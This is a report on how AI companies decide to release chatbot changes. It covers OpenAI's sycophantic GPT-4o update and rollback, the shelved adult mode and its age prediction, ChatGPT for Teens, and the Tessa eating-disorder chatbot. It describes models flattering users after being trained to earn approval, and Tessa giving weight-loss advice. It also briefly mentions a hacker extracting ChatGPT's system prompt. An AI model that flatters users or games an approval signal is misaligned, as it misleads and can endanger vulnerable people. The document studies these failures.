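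The example also shows why testing each change separately was misleading. If two changes each add 15 percentage points to an effective approval weight of 10%, either is harmless alone, but together they raise it to 40%. OpenAI said each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no weights, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

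### The decision to launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes what happened inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it every day.

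HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off, saying it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It acknowledges earlier discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o but says hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, the people making the decision could have learned exactly what the problem was by asking the team.

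No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the pre-release checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had already described the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

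OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results in automated evaluations and A/B tests and the doubts of some of its experts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the test results override the experts' informal "vibe checks".

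### What a test of approval can show

An A/B test is good at showing whether a change made users happier. If a company randomly assigns people to two versions and the group with the new one gives more thumbs up, the new version is very probably the reason. But users may give a thumbs up because a reply is helpful or because it is flattering, and a count of thumbs up can't separate the two. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without showing why users preferred the update.

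The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs up during training, then counted thumbs up to see whether the model was better. Any flattery the training encouraged would tend to raise the test score.

Made-up figures can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose one candidate update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and users prefer 90% of the sycophantic updates to the old version but only 60% of the others. A win in the A/B test then raises the odds of serious sycophancy by half. Suppose also that expert testers feel something is off in 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, so their doubts triple the odds. If the two results are independent, an update that wins the A/B test despite the experts' doubts has a one in three chance of being seriously sycophantic, compared with one in four based on the experts' doubts alone.

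If OpenAI cancelled every update that felt odd to a tester, it would release very little, since testers must dislike many harmless changes. But it could have held this update for a few days while people checked a sample of replies from the A/B test for flattery. The delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle.

Usage figures have a similar weakness. A person may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because they depend on it. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, OpenAI had reason not to treat users returning more often as proof that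 an update was good for them.

Short tests also miss effects that develop slowly. For example, someone might enjoy being praised for a week but regret it after three months. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and their experience would hardly change the average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) similarly notes that bad replies in sensitive conversations are so rare that small A/B tests measure them only with wide margins of error.

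### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked about the soggy cereal café, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The complaints are consistent with the A/B test, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users and most people may still have liked the new version.

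OpenAI watched users' feedback and its own data for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had a working chatbot throughout, so the company didn't need a separate fallback.

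The exposure formula gives a rough idea of the harm. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them got ten replies a week from GPT-4o, the model gave about 30 million replies an hour. Nobody has published what share of them were harmful. If it was one in a thousand, the model gave about 30,000 harmful replies an hour.

OpenAI gave days but few exact times, so we assume that the update reached everyone at noon on Friday, that the new prompt took effect at midnight on Sunday and halved the harmful share, and that the rollback ran steadily from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday.

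| Period | Hours | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full release to the prompt change | 60 | 1,800,000 |
| Prompt change to the start of the rollback | 12 | 180,000 |
| During the rollback, with half of users on the old version on average | 24 | 180,000 |
| Total | 96 | 2,160,000 |

The total could easily be ten times too high or too low, but the proportions don't depend on the guesses about traffic and the harmful share. On these timings, 83% of the harmful replies went out before OpenAI changed anything. There would have been 360,000 more without the prompt change, and making it a day earlier would have prevented another 360,000.

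### Why one fix was fast and the other thorough

OpenAI could edit the system prompt centrally without retraining the model. But the model had learned during training to please people, and a few lines of instruction can only partly counteract that. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect on a model's replies than changes to its training.

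The old prompt may have been part of the problem. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions from before and after the change. The hacker said differences between the two versions could explain some of the flattery. OpenAI itself attributed the flattery to the model's training.

The rollback replaced the model, so it removed everything the update had changed, including any improvements. It was slower than changing the prompt because OpenAI had to move a huge service from one model to another without overloading it. The company said the rollback took about 24 hours so that the service would stay stable and no new problems would be introduced. Changing the prompt first was sensible because it reduced the harm during the rollback.

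The rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG, and that Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had not finished a test for sycophancy, so it also had no good way to measure how much better an older version would have been. It also adjusted the restored model's system prompt.

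The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only about four days, so it can't explain most of a problem that the reporters trace through the spring and summer. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic.

### What OpenAI promised

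The most important promise in OpenAI's post of 2 May was to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI committed to stopping a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch.

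The company also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to expert spot checks in the final decision
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch and give feedback directly
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

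OpenAI said somebody would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, but it didn't say who. It also set no rule for how many testers have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. The promise gave the experts' doubts more weight but didn't clearly give any expert a veto.

### Whether it kept the promises

The first good evidence came with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI published sycophancy scores, where lower is better: 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the company also graded a random sample of replies to real users. It found 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users. This was a much better use of an A/B test because it measured sycophancy directly.

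The new scores have their own weakness, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader was used in training and testing, the model could have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises while keeping others. OpenAI didn't say whether the graders were different. Outside results are still encouraging. A study by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it struggled to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations.

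In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. It also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. The new tests cover some of the most serious harms an overly agreeable chatbot can cause, but a model can pass them and still praise a bad business plan.

At the same time, OpenAI was under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. No public evidence shows that the memo affected this release, but the company still wanted to increase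 the kind of daily use that had favoured HH.

GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its immediate predecessor on offline tests of emotional reliance and mental health, but better on both than the August version of GPT-5. Early measurements on real users suggested more emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence, and slightly better results on mental health. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. It published no sycophancy score for the model. Willison complained that OpenAI had said very little about what its benchmarks tested beyond naming the categories.

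A harder case came in August 2026, when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users held long conversations about self-harm and tried to draw out bad replies. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its tests with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

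As in April 2025, OpenAI gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning from another test. Its case was stronger this time because the test with real users measured bad replies rather than approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme. The company also published the bad result, in keeping with its promise to explain known limitations. But small online tests are weak evidence about rare harms. If one reply in 100,000 is bad and a test covers 100,000 replies, even a threefold increase would mean about three bad replies instead of one, which could easily be chance. OpenAI didn't say how many replies it had checked.

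Neither launch proves that OpenAI broke its main promise, because it could treat a problem as a possible reason to block a launch and still release a model whose score had fallen. But OpenAI didn't say publicly what score for emotional reliance or self-harm would have stopped either release. The GPT-5.6 card also has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it privately, since it promised to run the tests but didn't promise to publish the results.

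Court filings add serious allegations but little direct evidence about launches after April 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into a week for GPT-4o's original launch in 2024. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, uses the same admission. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Florida complaint presents sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI describes it as an unintended result of training. OpenAI favoured HH because users came back to it more often, which lies somewhere between deliberate design and an unintended result.

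Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, and accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. If that is true of recent releases, OpenAI has not kept the spirit of its promises, but the company can contest these allegations in court.

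The lawsuits and investigations could produce better evidence. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged. These records might show whether testers have objected to a launch since April 2025, and whether OpenAI listened.

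## ChatGPT's planned adult mode and the experts who opposed it

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of experts to advise it on users' well-being. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The council unanimously opposed this "adult mode" in January 2026, but OpenAI told the members that it planned to go ahead. OpenAI shelved the feature in March, after staff and investors had also objected. Like the testers whom OpenAI overruled before the GPT-4o update, the council could give advice, but OpenAI didn't need its approval.

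### What the council could do

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company, asking questions and helping define healthy uses of AI. It mentions no power to stop or delay a launch. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

The council had eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. A later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists only six, leaving out Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without explanation.

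Such advice can still change a product. Before the council existed, OpenAI consulted several of its future members about parental controls. They helped OpenAI decide which controls to build first and influenced the wording of the messages that tell parents their child may be in distress. But OpenAI had already decided to build the controls.

Advice that gets in the way of a product is easier to put off. After OpenAI's month-long study with MIT linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The critics may have been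 right about the study, but a break reminder is easy to add and does little harm if unnecessary.

If OpenAI had needed expert sign-off in January, the council's refusal would have stopped the launch, and the company would have had to change the feature, produce better evidence or persuade the members that they were wrong.

### The objection in January

The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January and that every member objected, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the material. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

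At least one council member saw value in some kinds of attachment to a chatbot. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reports that when the council was formed, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech said that for people without human company, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". Because the council included this view, its unanimous objection is stronger evidence than one from a group of committed opponents.

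The council's worry about dependence also had some support in OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in a January 2026 news story carried by LexisNexis. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change a lot. The estimate is for ChatGPT without erotica, so it can't show how much adult mode would have increased attachment.

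Altman justified going ahead by saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and wrote that "We are not the elected moral police of the world." According to the Journal, he also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI had narrowed the feature to text, with no erotic images, audio or video. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography.

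The argument for adult freedom is serious, because erotic fiction is legal in many countries and a company that refuses to write it is making a choice for its adult customers. But the council objected to a chatbot's ability to answer users, remember what they said last week and adapt to what they like, which a novel can't do. That objection would apply even if OpenAI could keep every minor out.

### Why OpenAI stopped

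OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". It also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming.

Later that month, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

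By then OpenAI had many reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and that engineers found this harder to reverse than expected. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about illegal acts such as incest, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. Employees had warned of compulsive use and of users drifting towards more extreme content. Some also asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.

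Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". A scandal at Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor, had alarmed them, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated child sexual abuse material, and even after xAI issued a fix, users could make sexualised images of people without their consent. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it was cutting side projects. It announced the closure of Sora, its video app, in the same week.

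Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the council's opposition contributed. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the January meeting, so the objection didn't stop it directly. But the council may have influenced the employees and investors who objected later, and the research OpenAI promised is about emotional attachment, one of the council's two main concerns. The Next Web suggests the investors' objections may have been decisive. If so, the outcome depended partly on how little money OpenAI expected to make from the feature, and a more profitable one with the same risks might have launched.

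Adult mode had no launch date as of 6 September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for everyone, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. In its March statement, OpenAI set no deadline for the research and did not specify what results would permit or rule out a launch.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

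OpenAI needed a way to tell who was an adult before it could offer erotica only to adults. It began introducing age prediction in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* calls an age check a necessary first step towards adult content.

Age prediction is a classifier that estimates whether an account's owner is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. None of these signals proves anyone's age, so the classifier could classify a teenager who asks about tax returns late at night as an adult, or a teacher who asks about school algebra at four in the afternoon as under 18.

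The Journal reported that at one point the system judged about 12% of minors to be adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives about 12 million minors who could have opened erotic chats.

That number depends on several assumptions:

- The 12% is a share of minors, and the accounts OpenAI tested resembled those of all 100 million.
- The error rate would have been the same at launch. OpenAI could have improved the system by then, but teenagers would also have had a new reason to fool it.
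- OpenAI would have opened adult mode to everyone whom the system judged to be an adult, without asking for further proof.

Twelve million minors could have got in, but many of them would never have tried. If one in twenty had, that would be 600,000 minors. But the system's predictions change over time, so more minors might have had access at some point during a year than in any single week.

The Next Web gives the error rate as about 10% and takes it to mean that the system could misjudge one user in ten, which is different from misjudging one minor in ten. Ten per cent of minors is 10 million people, but 10% of all 800 million users is 80 million. If errors were equally common at all ages, about 70 million of those 80 million would be adults misclassified as minors. A company that uses such a figure at a release gate has to specify which error it means, because letting a child into adult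 mode does a very different kind of harm from locking an adult out.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof. Both may be true, but neither shows that the system was good enough for this purpose. A 12% error rate might be acceptable for a filter on violent stories but not for erotica.

### Treating uncertain users as minors

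OpenAI's fallback for users whose age is unclear dates from September 2025, before it announced adult mode. Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) reports that ChatGPT uses its under-18 version "out of an abundance of caution" if OpenAI's tools can't confidently predict someone's age. This resembles failing closed, except that the user can still use the chatbot.

The fallback helps only when the system has low confidence in its age estimate, so it doesn't apply when the system classifies a 15-year-old as an adult with high confidence. OpenAI can catch more of these cases by raising the confidence required to treat someone as an adult, but the system will then treat more adults as minors.

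Any imperfect age classifier involves a trade-off between missing minors and wrongly restricting adults. Suppose the setting that misses 12% of minors also puts 5% of adults in the under-18 version. With 100 million minors and 700 million adults, 12 million minors would get the adult version and 35 million adults would get the under-18 version. A stricter setting might miss only 3% of minors but misplace 20% of adults. That would keep another 9 million minors out of the adult version but restrict another 105 million adults. The 5%, 3% and 20% are invented because OpenAI has not published both error rates for any setting.

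Adults wrongly kept out of the adult version lose access to some material, including sexual, romantic or violent role play and graphic violence. They can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an official identity document. In Italy they may need both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some people will still not want to send an outside company a picture of their face to write a violent novel. Verification also isn't available to every account, although OpenAI says adults can verify at any time if a new prediction moves them out of the adult version.

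The fallback also costs OpenAI money, because the company shows no advertisements in accounts it places in the teen version. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to avoid a very strict setting, in addition to its adult users' complaints.

For erotica, OpenAI could have avoided much of this trade-off by asking for proof of age from anyone who wanted to turn it on. Prediction errors would then have mattered far less, and adults with no interest in the feature would not have had to prove their age. OpenAI had promised erotica for verified adults, but The Next Web reports that the company's approach relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks. Proof of age would still leave a gap, because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the account owner has verified, so a teenager who borrows a parent's account would get access.

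### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a fuller version of the fallback, on 18 August 2026. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks, more often during long sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

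Moving a user to a safer version helps only if that version is safe. The children's charity Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens before its launch and again, on several kinds of account, between 25 August and 28 September, according to its report *ChatGPT for Teens*. The charity rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, said the new version behaved much like the old one when it came to warning parents, avoiding the role of a friend and refusing to do homework (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

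The missed alerts are the most worrying result. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. In a 30-minute conversation on another account, a tester wrote about planning suicide, and this didn't trigger an alert either. Nor did conversations lasting an hour.

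Fowler acknowledges that some of the protections worked. A few staged conversations can't show how often alerts fail for real teenagers, and they didn't test age prediction because the accounts had teenage ages from the start. But they do show that the alerts can miss explicit statements, so the alerts aren't safe to rely on. The fallback clearly disadvantages adults mistaken for teenagers, and its benefit to correctly identified teenagers is less certain.

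### How often clinicians agree

Experts with a veto must decide yes or no, but even specialists disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. OpenAI measured this disagreement in work with mental health clinicians that it published in October 2025. The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the chatbot's replies or gave general guidance.

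Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable, and called this level of agreement fair.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved half of all replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 74% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only six percentage points higher. OpenAI's post doesn't give the overall share of replies that clinicians approved, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The conversations were also deliberately difficult, and clinicians would probably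 agree more often about ordinary ones.

A simple model shows what this means for a release gate. Assume every reply is either acceptable or not, and that each clinician independently judges it correctly with probability q. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.74 gives q ≈ 0.85. The table shows the results of three rules for approving a reply.

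| Rule | Acceptable replies that pass | Unacceptable replies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician decides | 85% | 15% |
| Two out of three must approve | 94% | 6% |
| All three must approve | 61% | 0.4% |

With a single clinician, the result depends heavily on who is on duty. A majority vote of three makes fewer errors of both kinds. Requiring all three to agree lets almost nothing dangerous through, but it rejects nearly four in ten acceptable replies. A company might reasonably use the unanimous rule for replies about suicide methods and the majority rule for the rest.

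Many disagreements probably aren't mistakes, though the model counts them as mistakes. One psychiatrist may think a lonely user needs a warm reply, while another thinks warmth will deepen the user's dependence. Adding more clinicians won't settle that kind of dispute. Somebody has to choose a policy and write it down, and the clinicians can then judge whether a reply follows it.

Experts can disagree about single replies and still decide whether to sign off on a whole feature. Two clinicians might argue about one reply in four but agree that a chatbot fails too often. The company can also set a rule in advance, for example that no more than 2% of a fixed set of replies may be judged unacceptable by at least two of three reviewers. The council members agreed about adult mode without such a rule, perhaps because they were judging the idea of the product more than its wording.

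### Whether experts should have a veto

The best argument for giving outside experts a veto is that they don't depend on the launch the way a company's leaders do. Altman had announced adult mode publicly and expected it to help the business, so he had reasons to discount bad news. A veto also improves accountability because someone has to sign off on the feature, so if it goes wrong, investigators can find out who approved it and on what evidence. If experts only advise, a company can consult eight of them, ignore them and still tell the public that it works with experts.

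But OpenAI chose the council's members, and a veto would give the company a stronger reason to choose people likely to agree with it. To be independent, the council would need fixed terms and a rule against removing a member for saying no.

One argument against a veto is that the council's expertise was narrow. It had no specialist in suicide prevention, even though its most memorable warning was about suicide. Its members knew a lot about attachment and child development, but that gave them no special authority to decide whether adults should be free to read erotica. Their objection combined an expert prediction about harm with a judgement about how much risk adults may choose to take, which isn't a matter for experts.

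Experts with a veto may also be too cautious. People will blame them if they approve a feature and somebody dies, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when they refuse. A council that had to approve every change could have blocked ChatGPT from discussing sex at all, including with adults who had medical questions. OpenAI can also argue that it should decide because it will face the lawsuits, and that an outside psychologist's signature would let it shift the blame.

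These objections are good reasons to limit a veto to matters that experts can judge. For adult mode, OpenAI and the council could have agreed on a maximum share of minors who gain access and a standard to meet in a study of emotional dependence. The council could then have blocked the launch until OpenAI met both conditions, while OpenAI would still have decided whether to sell erotica. The company could be allowed to override the experts when they are plainly wrong, provided that a named executive has to publish the reasons. A company that sets up such an arrangement voluntarily can also abolish it when a launch is urgent, which is one reason regulators in some fields make approval compulsory.

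## The Tessa chatbot and clinical approval in the NHS

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Clinicians wrote its replies and tested it in a randomised trial. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put it on its website in February 2022. In May 2023, Tessa gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a long history of eating disorders. Unlike OpenAI's council, which opposed adult mode, Tessa's experts supported the product they had tested, but the company that ran the chatbot had since changed it. In England, two National Health Service (NHS) standards should prevent this by requiring a named clinician to approve the safety of software before a hospital uses it and to review it again when it changes.

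### What the clinicians built and tested

Tessa delivered a course of eight conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. The conversations covered subjects such as body image, bingeing and exercise. Tessa was rule-based, meaning that it chose from replies written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team improved it. Tessa received 52,129 comments from 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020, and the team read the transcripts at least once a month.

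Some of the scripted replies were harmful. When Tessa asked users to describe when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. A team member had written that reply, which would have suited most answers. The team replaced most of the cheerful stock phrases with neutral ones, and used software to choose between replies based on the tone of the user's comment. From 10 March 2020, the reviewers read 26,305 lines of comments and found several errors, all minor. All the reading took at most 60 hours over six months.

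If none of those 26,305 comments got a seriously harmful reply, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 8,800 on the rate of such replies. The true bound is looser, because each user sent many comments and the reviewers had no fixed marking scheme. Still, a clinician can read every reply a scripted chatbot can give and permanently delete the bad ones.

The team's randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months.

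| Outcome, compared with the waiting list | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Fell more (d = −0.20) | Fell more (d = −0.19) |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Fell more (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Odds of not developing an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 times as high (1.26 to 3.59) |
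| Belief in a thin ideal, depression, anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.20 is small, meaning that about 58% of the women on the waiting list improved less than the average woman who used the chatbot. The odds ratios look more impressive, but their practical meaning depends on how many women would have stayed well without the chatbot. For example, if 80% of the waiting list stayed well, an odds ratio of 2.37 would mean that about 90% of the chatbot group did.

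These are good results for a cheap program that needs no staff to run the conversations. But the women on the waiting list got nothing, so the trial can't show whether the scripts worked better than any other friendly course. It also measured average benefit, which is weak evidence about rare harm. If half the women got the chatbot and it seriously harmed none of them, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would still be about 1 in 117.

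### What the vendor changed

Cass, a San Francisco company formerly called X2AI, ran Tessa for NEDA for free. Later in 2022 it added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). The upgrade included what Cass called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which let Tessa compose new replies.

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the contract allowed the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the contract. Tessa's designers don't seem to have known about the change. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that in May 2023, months after the upgrade, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped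 lead the design team, told NPR that Tessa couldn't "go off the rails".

There had been earlier complaints. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), another NPR story, reports that in October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this text was part of the old script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written it. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature early in 2023, though Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

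Then in late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered tips on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

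Much of this is ordinary dieting advice, which helps explain why Cass's safeguards didn't stop it. Rauws said the chatbot drew only on authoritative sources and added disclaimers to its generated answers, but weight-loss advice from an authoritative source can still be dangerous for someone with anorexia. A general filter for harmful content would probably have let the reply through, whereas an eating disorder specialist would have rejected it.

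By then, the Tessa on NEDA's website produced answers differently from the version in the trial and, in Maxwell's case, was answering a different kind of user. The trial was still good evidence about the old scripts, but it provided no evidence about replies a model would generate later. Sign-off therefore has to name a version and its intended users. Otherwise, a vendor can replace what clinicians approved while keeping its name and reputation.

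### How NEDA withdrew Tessa, and what help remained

On social media, NEDA first called Maxwell's account a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots, according to Fortune (2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the fault. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. In an early statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said that someone had "hacked" the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". It later blamed Cass's upgrade.

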